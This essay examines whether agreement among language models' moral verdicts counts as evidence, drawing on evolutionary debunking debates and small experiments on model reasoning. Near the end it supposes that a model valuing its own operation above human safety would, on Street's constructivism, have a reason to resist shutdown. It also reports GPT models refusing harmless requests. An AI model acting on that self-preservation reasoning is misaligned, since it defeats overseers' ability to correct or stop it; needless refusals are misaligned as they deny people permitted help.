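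Mathematicians proved this for the prime 3 in 1971. For 5, they had not shown even that the average had an upper limit, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report. A system of AI agents has now proved that the average for 5 is 2. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the system.

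These models learned their mathematics from people. Torres cites a number theorist who said that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. But none of that work contained the proof. So the fact that a model learned from human text doesn't imply that it can only repeat that text.

In an earlier worked example, no number of models could raise your confidence above 80%, because they could only reveal the human consensus. Suppose you were 95% sure of the Riemann hypothesis in 2025 because most mathematicians believed it. Ten models that repeated this opinion would have added no evidence and left you at 95%, whereas the proof is new evidence that makes you practically certain. The mathematical results show that models can add to what people know, but not that they do so whenever they agree.

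### Why moral verdicts are harder to check

Readers can accept Claude's proof without trusting Claude, because Lean checks whether each step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). If a step does follow, it doesn't matter whether its author found it by insight or by luck, or whether the author is human. On the day Alpöge released his proof, someone else posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis, and Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

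A debunking argument doesn't undermine a belief once we can check the belief in some other way. Someone who has taken the pill in Joyce's example, which causes a belief about Napoleon, can look up who won at Waterloo. Developers can also check mathematical answers during training, so they can reward answers that no rater could have produced, but they have no such check for moral verdicts.

Software could check whether a moral argument's conclusion follows from its premises. For example, it could confirm that if eating meat causes needless suffering, and causing needless suffering is wrong, then eating meat is wrong. Scientists could investigate how much animals suffer, but there is no agreed test of whether causing needless suffering is wrong.

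Mathematical proofs also start from premises that nobody has proved. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, but those guarantees assume set theory. Vavova notes that some debunking arguments would threaten mathematical beliefs as well as moral ones. But mathematicians who doubt the axioms of set theory can agree that a theorem follows from them, which is usually what they want to know. People who ask whether euthanasia is wrong want to know more than whether its wrongness follows from a premise they may not accept.

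Without a check, it is also harder to accept a moral conclusion that nobody understands. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and mathematicians can accept the result long before anyone has absorbed them. Suppose a model produced an argument of that length that keeping pets is gravely wrong. We would have no program to check the conclusion, and we couldn't judge the reasons ourselves.

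### The premise that debunkers of models need

Someone who wants to dismiss the models' moral agreement without dismissing their mathematics can use a narrower premise:

*If only human opinion rewarded a model's verdicts, and only human opinion can test them, those verdicts by themselves justify no more confidence than human opinion already does.*

This still applies to ten models that all condemn bribery, but not to the Riemann proof, which computers can check. The words "by themselves" matter, because a model might also give an argument that people had overlooked and could then assess. Whether training can produce such moral reasoning is a separate question.

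Under the narrower premise, we need some reason to trust models before we count their agreement as extra evidence. This requirement leads to general scepticism only if we apply it to all our beliefs at once, though it may resemble the standard Vavova rejects. A court can ask an expert witness for proof of expertise without doubting everything else the court knows. We also have positive evidence against treating the models as independent, since they often make the same mistakes on exam questions.

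Vavova's dilemma also doesn't affect the redundancy charge. You can learn that models copied human opinion without assuming anything about which moral opinions are true, just as you can learn that four witnesses copied a fifth without knowing what happened. The off-track charge is more vulnerable to the dilemma, because it is the claim that the models' verdicts have no connection to the moral truth. Someone who makes it has to assume something about that truth or argue, as Koon does, from how easily the verdicts could have been different.

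There is no agreed way to check human moral beliefs either, so the same argument limits how much support agreement among people can add. But the argument doesn't give us a reason to give up the moral beliefs people agree on, because it doesn't show how reliable the shared source of those beliefs is.

To reach scepticism about human ethics, a debunker needs a stronger premise. The premise that beliefs are unjustified without an independent check would go too far, because we can't check memory without relying on memory. Koon's version adds that selection shaped our moral instincts for purposes other than truth, and that no other faculty can confirm them. Koon concludes that if moral realism is true, our moral beliefs are unjustified. This premise threatens human ethics, but a debunker doesn't need it to show that models' agreement is redundant.

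People can also test moral beliefs without a test that everyone accepts. For example, they reject a principle when it implies something they find monstrous, though they sometimes disagree about what is monstrous. Such disagreement matters little when the question is whether to torture someone for fun, but much more for euthanasia, where people on each side can test their principles carefully and still reach opposite conclusions.

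## Can reasoning take a mind beyond what it inherited?

Testing moral principles would achieve more if reason could discover truths that evolution never prepared us to find. It has done so in quantum physics and higher-dimensional geometry, though being right about these subjects gave our ancestors no advantage. Some realists think reason can do the same in ethics. On their view, natural selection gave humans a general capacity to reason because it was useful, and people later used it to reach moral conclusions that selection did not favour.

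Derek Parfit suggested that selection favoured the ability to respond to reasons. Street quotes this suggestion as an example of tracking, but it fits this reply too. An animal that can tell good evidence from bad will be better at finding food. If the same ability also lets it recognise moral reasons, some of its moral beliefs could be correct even though selection favoured none of them in particular. Unlike a third-factor reply, this one gives moral truth a role in explaining what people believe.

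### Reasons and causes

The philosopher William FitzPatrick has defended this reply at length. His entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts with a mathematical example. A woman believes that there is a prime number between 5,000 and 10,000. When asked why, she cites a proof that there is always a prime between any whole number greater than 1 and its double. Her reasons explain her belief, and nobody looks for an evolutionary cause. Someone acting on a hypnotist's suggestion may also give reasons, but those are rationalisations that don't explain the action.

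FitzPatrick thinks many moral beliefs are like the belief about primes. People think human trafficking is wrong because it causes terrible suffering and violates its victims' rights. According to realists, those features do make it wrong, so people believe it is wrong because they have recognised what makes it wrong. FitzPatrick calls such thinking autonomous, meaning it follows the standards of its subject rather than evolved tendencies.

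FitzPatrick accepts that some moral beliefs are rationalisations. People who condemned interracial marriage probably did so out of prejudice and then invented justifications. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks most moral judgements work this way. He cites a study in which people condemned cleaning a toilet with the national flag, and their feelings predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did. FitzPatrick replies that these people may have thought disrespect was wrong whether or not it harmed anyone. Haidt also allows that people, especially philosophers, sometimes reason their way to a moral verdict.

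FitzPatrick's best evidence comes from beliefs that evolution can hardly explain, such as the view that we should impoverish ourselves to help distant strangers, or stop having children. People who hold such beliefs have clearly gone beyond what helped our ancestors reproduce, but a belief can be free of selection's influence and still be false.

### Universal benevolence

The best-known candidate for a moral truth discovered by reason is the principle of universal benevolence. *The Point of View of the Universe*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes this principle as a requirement to promote the good of everyone generally. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that reason supports it but also requires each of us to pursue our own good, and he could not say which to follow when the two conflict.

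In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), de Lazari-Radek and Singer use Street's argument to decide between egoism and universal benevolence. As Hauskeller (2015) explains, they argue that her critique undermines egoism but not universal benevolence, because selection favoured self-interest rather than equal concern for everyone.

Universal benevolence requires us to promote everyone's good but doesn't specify what is good for them. To apply it, we need beliefs such as that suffering is bad, and selection favoured that belief as strongly as it favoured self-interest. If the origin of self-interest discredits it, the belief about suffering seems to be discredited too, which leaves us with no good to promote. But if we can defend the belief about suffering despite its origin, an egoist may be able to defend self-interest in the same way.

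De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that anyone in pain can tell directly that the pain is bad. That may be right, but then their case rests on experience as well as reasoning. Crisp (2025), revisiting the argument in an article with the same title, also considers disagreement between thoughtful people and is more sceptical.

### Where the premises come from

Street replies to the appeal to reason that the judgements we use to test our values are as contaminated by evolution as the values we test. She accepts that reflection has greatly changed what people value, but denies that it can correct for this contamination.

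Someone might argue for universal benevolence like this: my pain is bad, and there is nothing special about me, so everyone's pain is equally bad. Selection gave us the belief that our own pain is bad, and the claim that there is nothing special about me takes us beyond it. But that claim is also an evaluative judgement. An egoist thinks I have a special reason to prevent a pain because it is mine, and can consistently say that you have the same kind of reason to prevent yours, so logic alone doesn't refute the egoist.

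FitzPatrick objects that Street assumes what she needs to prove. Selection contaminates all our moral reflection only if it shaped nearly all our moral beliefs, and someone who thinks people have discovered moral truths by reflection has no reason to grant that it did. Some of our moral intuitions may come from more recent experience of what is valuable.

McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, sides with Street on this point. He argues that we can't work out whether an act is wrong without some prior idea of what makes acts wrong. If we got that idea by reflecting, that reflection also needed a starting point. FitzPatrick appeals to emotional experience, but McKay answers that our emotional dispositions are as clearly a product of evolution as anything. He compares the realist to a scientist who gets inaccurate measurements from his assistants and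 can't correct them by thinking harder about them.

Russ Shafer-Landau proposes starting from beliefs that gave our ancestors no advantage, such as that all people have equal moral worth. McKay replies that these beliefs may have come from culture, and cultures also favour some beliefs for reasons unrelated to truth. The belief that contraception is wrong can spread because people who hold it have more children, and the belief that people should be judged on competence rather than class may spread because it makes societies richer. If neither biological nor cultural selection shaped a belief, McKay thinks that counts against it, because selection made faculties such as eyesight reliable.

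Shafer-Landau and Terence Cuneo have also suggested that some moral truths need no moral premises, because anyone who understands the concepts of cruelty and wrongness can see that cruelty is wrong. McKay replies that anyone who understands the concept of a mermaid can see that mermaids have tails, but they can't learn from the concept whether there are any mermaids. Similarly, if "cruel" already implies "wrong", we still have to find out whether any act is cruel in that sense.

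McKay is right that reflection needs starting points, but his examples from culture show only that a belief could have spread without being true. He grants that people may now hold such a belief for good reasons. FitzPatrick and Street disagree about whether they do.

### When reflection helps

David Enoch suggests, in a passage FitzPatrick quotes, that if our initial beliefs are not too far off, reasoning can bring them closer to the truth by removing contradictions and arbitrary distinctions. A small calculation shows how much this depends on the accuracy of the initial beliefs.

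Suppose you consult three intuitions about a yes-or-no moral question and accept the answer that at least two of them support. If each intuition is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, your answer will be right 78% of the time. If each is right only 30% of the time, your answer will be right 22% of the time. The method is therefore more accurate than a single intuition when the intuitions are usually right, and less accurate when they are usually wrong. Both effects are smaller if the intuitions share their errors.

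Street can therefore accept Enoch's whole account of how reflection works and still deny that reflection helps, because they disagree about how good the starting points are, and reflection alone can't settle that.

### Reasoning that models learn from mathematics

Developers train models to reason by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and coding, and people then ask the same models about ethics. This closely parallels human evolution, which favoured reasoning for one purpose in minds that now also use it for another. Models are better placed than humans in one respect, because their training rewarded true answers in mathematics, whereas selection favoured human reasoning only so far as it helped people reproduce.

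Habits learned from mathematics, such as looking for counterexamples and noticing contradictions, carry over to moral reasoning, but mathematics doesn't supply moral premises. For example, a model that is good at mathematics can see that if causing needless suffering is wrong and eating meat causes needless suffering, then eating meat is wrong. But it learned from human text and ratings that causing needless suffering is wrong.

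Such an argument can still tell us something new. Suppose you are 90% confident of each of its two premises but have never put them together, and you are only 50% confident of its conclusion, that eating meat is wrong. Because the conclusion follows from the premises, it can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance of that is at most 10% plus 10%, so you should be at least 80% confident that eating meat is wrong. A model that finds this argument has given you more than a report of what people think about eating meat. The redundancy charge fails for that conclusion, though a debunker can still say that the premises are off-track.

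The calculation assumes that you keep your confidence in the premises. If you were 95% sure that eating meat was acceptable, the argument shows that your beliefs conflict, but not which one to give up. A model that settled every such conflict in favour of the belief most common in its training text would only be making the views people had written down more consistent.

For reasoning to be a second route to moral truth, the model's arguments would have to determine its verdicts, not just accompany them. The model would also need premises that are roughly right, or a way to correct wrong ones that doesn't just defer to its training text or its raters.

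### Asking models what matters

A few people have informally tested whether models can reach moral conclusions independently. In one test, the experimenter told five AI systems, including versions of Gemini and Grok, to be rational and unbiased and to follow the evidence, then asked whether anything matters. All five tended to say that some things do, and they based their answers on suffering, wellbeing and consciousness.

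The experimenter considered several explanations that don't involve independent reasoning. Post-training might teach models to say pleasant things. Asking for rationality and evidence might steer them towards consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), moral realism, or the writings of people who favour such views. Or the models might average what moral philosophers have written. The experimenter found none of these fully convincing. For example, a version of Mistral with so few restrictions that it would explain how to build a bomb gave much the same answers.

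The explanations could all be partly true, and 20 to 30 exchanges are too few to distinguish between them. The answers also varied with the wording of the prompt. The bare question "Does anything matter?" tended to produce nihilistic or existentialist answers, while a request to answer as the average philosopher seemed to leave more room for virtue and justice. The experimenter took the difference between short and long prompts as evidence that models don't simply repeat the most common view. But different wordings may lead a model to draw on different parts of its training text, which would explain the difference at least as easily. The test included no base models, which would have helped to show what post-training contributed.

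### An invented species

Another experimenter tried to exclude human moral opinion by inventing a situation that nobody had written about. Models played the director of a mining company on a planet inhabited by the Veth, creatures that form lasting social bonds, solve problems and show distress when separated. The company could capture them and use them as unpaid labour, which would cut costs by 40% and triple output. No law protected the Veth, and nobody outside would ever find out. The experimenter told the models to hold no prior ethical views and to reason from first principles.

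The experimenter ran five models 20 times each and reported that 97 of the 100 runs rejected the plan, but the accompanying table doesn't support that figure. One model refused to answer in all 20 of its runs, which leaves 80 answers. By the experimenter's own classification, 51 of these rejected the plan and treated the Veth's interests as morally relevant. Another 22 rejected it mainly for business reasons, such as the risk of resistance. The remaining seven accepted the plan or gave no clear verdict against it. In total, 73 of the 80 answers rejected the plan, and fewer than two-thirds of the 80 clearly did so on moral grounds.

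The share of clear moral rejections rose from 50% for the smallest model to 80% for Qwen 3 32B. The experimenter suggested that better reasoning leads to moral conclusions, but acknowledged that the samples were too small to show this and that nobody else had checked the classification.

Even a larger experiment of this kind would not remove what the models had learned. They had never read about the Veth, but they had read many arguments against slavery and cruelty to animals, and those arguments apply to any creature with interests. Similarly, a child who has learned to multiply can multiply numbers she has never seen without having discovered multiplication herself. The experimenter recognised that telling a model to set its ethical views aside doesn't delete them.

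The instructions also supplied some of the moral thinking, through a series of questions. The first two were what it means for a creature to have interests and what follows from overriding them. The next was whether being able to act without consequences towards such creatures was itself an important consideration, and the last was whether the plan was justifiable. Someone who had never thought about slavery could guess from these questions what kind of answer was wanted.

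In one run, the smallest model correctly inferred that the Veth had interests, then recommended using their problem-solving abilities for the company's benefit. Its factual reasoning resembled that in the runs where models rejected the plan, but it lacked, or didn't apply, the premise that the Veth's interests count against exploiting them. Understanding a creature's interests is not enough to make them a reason to stop, since a skilled torturer also understands what the victim feels. So even if more capable models are better at taking the perspective of those affected, as the experimenter thought, they could still lack that premise.

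### Judging the steps

To learn whether reasoning shapes moral judgments, researchers have to examine the reasoning itself. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found that only 27 of the 69 papers they surveyed assessed the quality of models' reasoning. None tested whether the reasons a model gave led to its verdict. Haidt's suspicion about people therefore also applies to models, which might reach a verdict first and then produce a plausible justification.

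Snoswell and colleagues recommend breaking moral reasoning into steps and comparing models with human experts at each one. A model should identify which facts matter, connect them with reasons, and build a valid argument for a sensible conclusion. They also object that most test scenarios come with the relevant facts already picked out, when picking them out is 99% of the task. The story of the Veth has this fault, because it includes little about them beyond the features that make exploiting them seem wrong.

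Lazar describes his group's newer results in an essay for the Cosmos Institute. In one study, researchers took 1,000 written cases and hid the moral problem in each among irrelevant details, and capable models still picked out much the same relevant facts. Another study used dilemmas for which philosophers had written detailed scoring criteria. The best models had scored only 60% to 70% on these, but when Lazar and Menghang Zhu asked models to write the criteria themselves, the models scored up to 89% and wrote more clearly than the philosophers. Lazar concludes that reasoning about single written cases is either solved or solvable.

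These results make it hard to claim that models can't reason about ethics at all. But the criteria list what philosophers already consider relevant, so a high score could mean that a model has learned to argue like a philosopher. It doesn't show that the model can find something philosophers have missed.

The group's study of coherence bears more directly on that. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, in which each statement gave more reason to choose it than the one below, as it would if it saved more lives. They then had models choose repeatedly between each statement and an unrelated one. A model with coherent values should choose a statement more often the higher it is on the ladder. A base model scored 10% on this measure, and the best models scored between 70% and 80%.

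The models seemed more coherent on subjects close to those their post-training covered. Lazar suspects that on other subjects they fall back on the jumble of views in the base model, but his group has yet to test this. If he is right, that is evidence against the idea that the models' moral verdicts come from a general capacity to reason, which should also work on unfamiliar subjects. But forcing a model to choose between odd statements may be a poor test of what it can do when it works through an argument.

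Rewards can also override what a model's reasoning would support. Lazar's group asked models to help people get around unjust or absurd rules in ways that would harm nobody. GPT models refused these requests almost as often as requests they were justified in refusing, while Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the two. Lazar attributes the refusals to post-training, not to a lack of ability.

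### What would show that the steps matter

Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, which was then a capital crime in England. He argued from a premise many of his contemporaries could accept, that punishment is justified only if it prevents a greater harm, and he went through the supposed harms one by one. Almost everyone around him held the opposite view, and he never published the essay. His conclusion is hard to explain as something his society taught him or rewarded him for.

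Street could reply that Bentham still relied on evolved beliefs about pleasure and pain. His example shows that reasoning can lead people to opinions very different from those of their society, but it can't show that his premises were true.

The equivalent for a model would be a well-argued verdict that most of its training text opposed and that no rater had rewarded. Researchers could test for this with a model trained only on text from before 1785, if its developers had rewarded its reasoning only in mathematics. If it produced Bentham's argument without hints, copying would be a poor explanation. But researchers would have to count the model's failures as well as its successes, because a model that produces a thousand unpopular verdicts will probably hit on a few that later generations accept.

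Researchers would also have to check that the model's argument led to its verdict. If they changed a premise or removed a step so that the argument no longer supported the verdict, the verdict should change. If they asked the model to defend the opposite conclusion, it should have more difficulty doing so. Models that can argue at length for nihilism on request may fail this test.

The most informative experiment would start several models from conflicting moral premises and have them reason without rewarding any particular verdict. If they continued to disagree, or moved only towards views common in their training text, their starting points would mostly explain their conclusions. If they agreed on something that none of their training texts had favoured, and for reasons that critics could not fault, their reasoning would explain much of the agreement. Shared errors of reasoning might still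 explain the result, so the arguments would need as much scrutiny as the agreement.

Nobody can run this experiment on people, because they all share one evolutionary history. If models did converge in this way, FitzPatrick would have some evidence that moral reasoning can correct the beliefs it starts from. Street and McKay doubt that it can do this in humans.

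## What changes if moral truth depends on human attitudes?

Reflection improves moral beliefs only if they start close enough to the truth. This is a problem for realists, who think moral truth does not depend on what people value, because that truth might be far from the values evolution gave us. Street avoids the problem by holding that what is good or right does depend on what people value, so evolution could not have led their values as a whole away from the truth.

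### Street's constructivism

Views of this kind differ over how moral truth depends on attitudes. Street uses constructivism as her example, and Barbosa (2019), in *Entre Cila e Caríbdis*, notes that she has since defended a version of it. According to constructivism, you have a reason to do something if, in reflective equilibrium, you would judge that you do. You reach reflective equilibrium by comparing your judgements and revising or dropping those that conflict until they fit together.

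This leaves room for mistakes. Suppose a man thinks that foreigners deserve worse treatment than his neighbours. He also thinks nobody should suffer for something they didn't choose, and he knows nobody chooses where they are born. If he would give up his view of foreigners after thinking this through, that view is already mistaken, however sincerely he holds it.

Street accepts that natural selection strongly shaped the values people start with, and she leaves the details to scientists. Nearly everyone thinks it is bad to break a bone. Selection would have led us to this belief whether or not it matched an independent truth, so a realist has to explain why it does match. Street instead holds that "valuing was (and still is) prior to value". On her view, selection gave us the belief, and breaking a bone is bad because the belief holds up against the rest of our values.

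If moral truth depends on people's attitudes, different attitudes would bring different standards, as in Dale and Saad's comparison with etiquette. Darwin's bee-like people could then be right that they ought to kill their brothers. The causal premise of the debunking argument may be entirely true, but the epistemic premise fails, because selection can't have led our values as a whole away from the moral truth if that truth is whatever those values support on reflection.

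### Learning from a record of attitudes

Language models learned from human text that the plural of "mouse" is "mice". Nobody thinks this makes their agreement suspect. English speakers' usage makes "mice" correct, and the text records that usage.

For a realist, pretraining rewards something other than moral truth, because a model does best by matching how often people wrote that breaking a promise is wrong. But if most people's disapproval is what makes an act wrong, a model that has learned how many people disapprove of breaking promises has learned the fact that determines whether breaking them is wrong. We would then have reason to trust models' verdicts because they came from people.

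This answers the off-track charge but not the redundancy charge. Suppose a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen adults finds that 70% disapprove of some act, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Ten new surveys of the same size would together reduce the margin to about 1 point, but printing ten copies of the first survey would leave it at 3. If the first survey missed people without telephones, every copy would miss them too. Models that learned from much the same text are more like copies of one survey than new surveys.

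If the majority's attitudes determine what is wrong, then human agreement makes an act wrong, rather than only providing evidence that it is. Keeping pets would become wrong if nearly everyone came to disapprove of it. If only the models came to disapprove, their judgments would misrepresent human attitudes. So the parity argument fails on this view, because dismissing the models' agreement as copying casts no doubt on human agreement.

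If your neighbours are like you, what they think after careful reflection is some evidence of what you would think, even though, on Street's view, their attitudes don't determine your reasons.

### Whose attitudes count?

Training text over-represents people who write a lot, especially in English and in rich countries. It also includes views that its writers don't hold, such as the speeches novelists write for murderers. When models judge disloyalty more leniently than American adults do, a realist can ask which judgment is right, but if majority attitudes determine what is wrong in America, the American adults are right by definition.

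Anyone who thinks moral truth depends on attitudes has to say whose attitudes matter. Dale and Saad discuss this as a question about which values to give AI systems. The candidates include the preferences people actually have, those they would have if they were fully informed and reasoned well, and the preferences of every being that matters morally. People's preferences conflict, so someone also has to choose how to combine them. Dale and Saad point out that some people are sadists. Excluding their preferences is hard to justify without a moral judgement that doesn't itself come from counting preferences.

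On Street's view, each person's reasons depend on that person's own attitudes, so she doesn't need to combine different people's preferences. But this makes training text less useful as evidence of what a particular person should do. Suppose a woman asks several models whether she should take a job far from her ageing father. She can learn from them what people generally think, but the answer depends on what she would conclude after reflecting on her own values. Answering good questions from one model could help her more than getting the same general answer from ten, because her replies would contain evidence that the training text lacks.

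Post-training adds some evidence about attitudes, since ratings show what the raters approve of and written principles show what the developer wants. But neither group's attitudes have special authority over what other people ought to do. Post-training can also hide evidence. A model that has learned to avoid taking sides on abortion may contain a lot of information about people's attitudes to abortion that its answers don't reveal.

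### Actual attitudes or considered ones?

If the majority's actual attitudes determined what was wrong, people who condemned slavery in a society that approved of it would have been mistaken. A company could also make its model's moral verdicts true by persuading everyone to accept them. These are good reasons to prefer a view like Street's, on which moral truth depends on the attitudes that would survive reflection.

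This choice affects how we judge the vintage model talkie's answer that marriages between people of different races are unsuccessful for lack of harmony. Suppose most people in 1930 agreed with that answer. If actual attitudes determine the truth, talkie's answer is right about 1930, GPT-5.5's is right about today, and the two don't really conflict. On Street's view, people in 1930 may have been wrong by their own standards, because their opinion depended partly on a factual claim about how such marriages turn out, and they might have changed their minds if they had looked into it.

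A model therefore has to predict what people would think after reflection, not just copy what they currently think. The training text helps because it contains arguments and accounts of people who changed their minds, as well as opinions.

Models might also detect conflicts among people's values that people have missed. Street's objection to relying on reflection no longer applies if moral truth is whatever survives reflection. If a model finds a real conflict among your values, you may learn something about what you ought to do that no opinion poll would have shown. The redundancy charge therefore fails here, as it did with the earlier argument about eating meat.

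When your moral beliefs conflict, which one you would give up depends on how firmly you hold each. Training text shows how often people express a view, but it gives much less evidence of what they would sacrifice to keep it. A model can become consistent by dropping values that people would have kept.

Researchers could test this by showing people a conflict among their values, giving them time and good arguments on each side, and comparing what they decide with what models had predicted. The test would be imperfect, since people in a study can stop reflecting too early or give in to a persuasive argument. Still, on Street's view it would test moral accuracy, whereas a realist would say it only measures how well models predict people.

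### Could models have moral truths of their own?

Street's account covers any creature, human or not, that values things and can reflect on what it values. In her view, valuing can be as simple as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its young. We don't know whether models have anything like this. If they don't, nothing is good or bad from their point of view, and their moral verdicts can only be about human values.

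Suppose a model had values and, on reflection, still cared more about staying in operation than about human safety. On Street's account, it would have a reason to resist shutdown, and it wouldn't be making a mistake. We could have an equally good reason to shut it down. If a hundred models with the same values agreed that resistance was justified, they might all be right about their own reasons, but their agreement would be no evidence about ours.

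One could avoid this result by saying that only human attitudes determine moral truth, but that restriction needs a defence. Dale and Saad imagine finding out that people are biased against digital minds only because of the opportunities for cooperation our ancestors happened to have. Such a discovery might debunk the decision to leave out digital minds' preferences.

The same difficulty arises for humans. On Street's account, a sadist whose values fit together perfectly would have no reason to stop hurting people. Many people will find this harder to believe than moral realism.

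### Can constructivism be debunked?

People who think moral truth depends on attitudes usually think this is true regardless of anyone's attitude toward the claim itself. Dale and Saad point out that such a claim may itself be open to debunking, since evolution might have led us to accept it for reasons unrelated to its truth. Street replies to a similar objection in a note by imagining an alien who has the concept of value but whose values are completely different from ours. The alien could follow the Darwinian dilemma to the same conclusion as Street, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the values evolution gave us.

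This is a good defence of the general claim that value depends on attitudes, but it helps less in choosing between versions of that claim. The example of slavery counts against relying on actual attitudes because we are convinced that slavery was wrong even where most people approved of it. An alien who didn't care about slavery would not find the example persuasive. Yet the choice between actual and considered attitudes greatly affects how much we should trust a model that copies current opinion.

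We also can't adopt constructivism just because it would solve a problem. Dale and Saad note that if realism made it impossible to know which values to give an AI system, that wouldn't show that realism was false.

Allowing for moral error also makes some debunking arguments possible again. In Dale and Saad's example, someone believes that it is always wrong to waste food, but would drop the belief after reflecting on all the facts, including certain facts about evolution. On a constructivist view, evidence for those evolutionary facts is then evidence that the belief is *false*, not just evidence that weakens its justification. A model that learned the belief from human text would reflect people's attitudes correctly but still be wrong about morality.

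### Copp's middle position

David Copp ties moral truth to human needs instead of moral opinions. People need to live in societies, but conflict makes that difficult, and a shared moral code helps. In *Varieties of Moral Naturalism*, Copp (2012) proposes roughly that an act is morally required if the "ideal code", the one that would do most to solve this problem, requires it. The ideal code could forbid something that everybody in a society approves of, which is why Copp counts as a realist. But human attitudes matter indirectly, because a good code helps people live the kinds of lives they want.

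Copp accepts that moral beliefs evolved because they were useful. On the account Barbosa describes, selection made our ancestors inclined to cooperate and able to follow shared norms. Norms that promoted peace and stability then spread through cultural evolution, and people came to hold moral beliefs that supported them. If moral truth depends on what helps a society meet its needs, these beliefs should be roughly true, and reflection can improve them. Copp calls this "quasi-tracking".

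On Copp's view, models could do more than report moral opinion. Their training text contains histories, crime statistics and studies of what happened when countries changed their laws. A model might infer from these that a harsh punishment for theft does more harm than good, even if most people who wrote about it supported it. Several models that relied on the same studies would still not provide independent evidence, but other researchers could check the result by collecting new data. People would also have to agree on what it means for a society to do well.

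According to Barbosa, Street replies with a second dilemma. If Copp's theory implies that we have reason to follow the ideal code, it assumes that the things evolution led us to value really are valuable, and the coincidence remains unexplained. If the theory has no such implication, it escapes the original dilemma but is no longer an account of how anyone should live. It would be like an explanation of the purpose served by table manners or by the Jim Crow segregation laws, which someone could accept without seeing any reason to obey the rules.

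Copp rejects the comparison with manners. He holds that an act's wrongness is itself a moral reason not to do it, whether or not the person cares. But he also recognises a separate kind of practical reason, which comes from living by one's own values. A thief who cares only about money could therefore have a decisive moral reason to stop stealing and a decisive practical reason to continue.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, raises a related worry about realism. He argues that knowing the facts about what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do. If a model had worked out the ideal code perfectly and told the thief that stealing is wrong, he could agree and still ask why he should stop.
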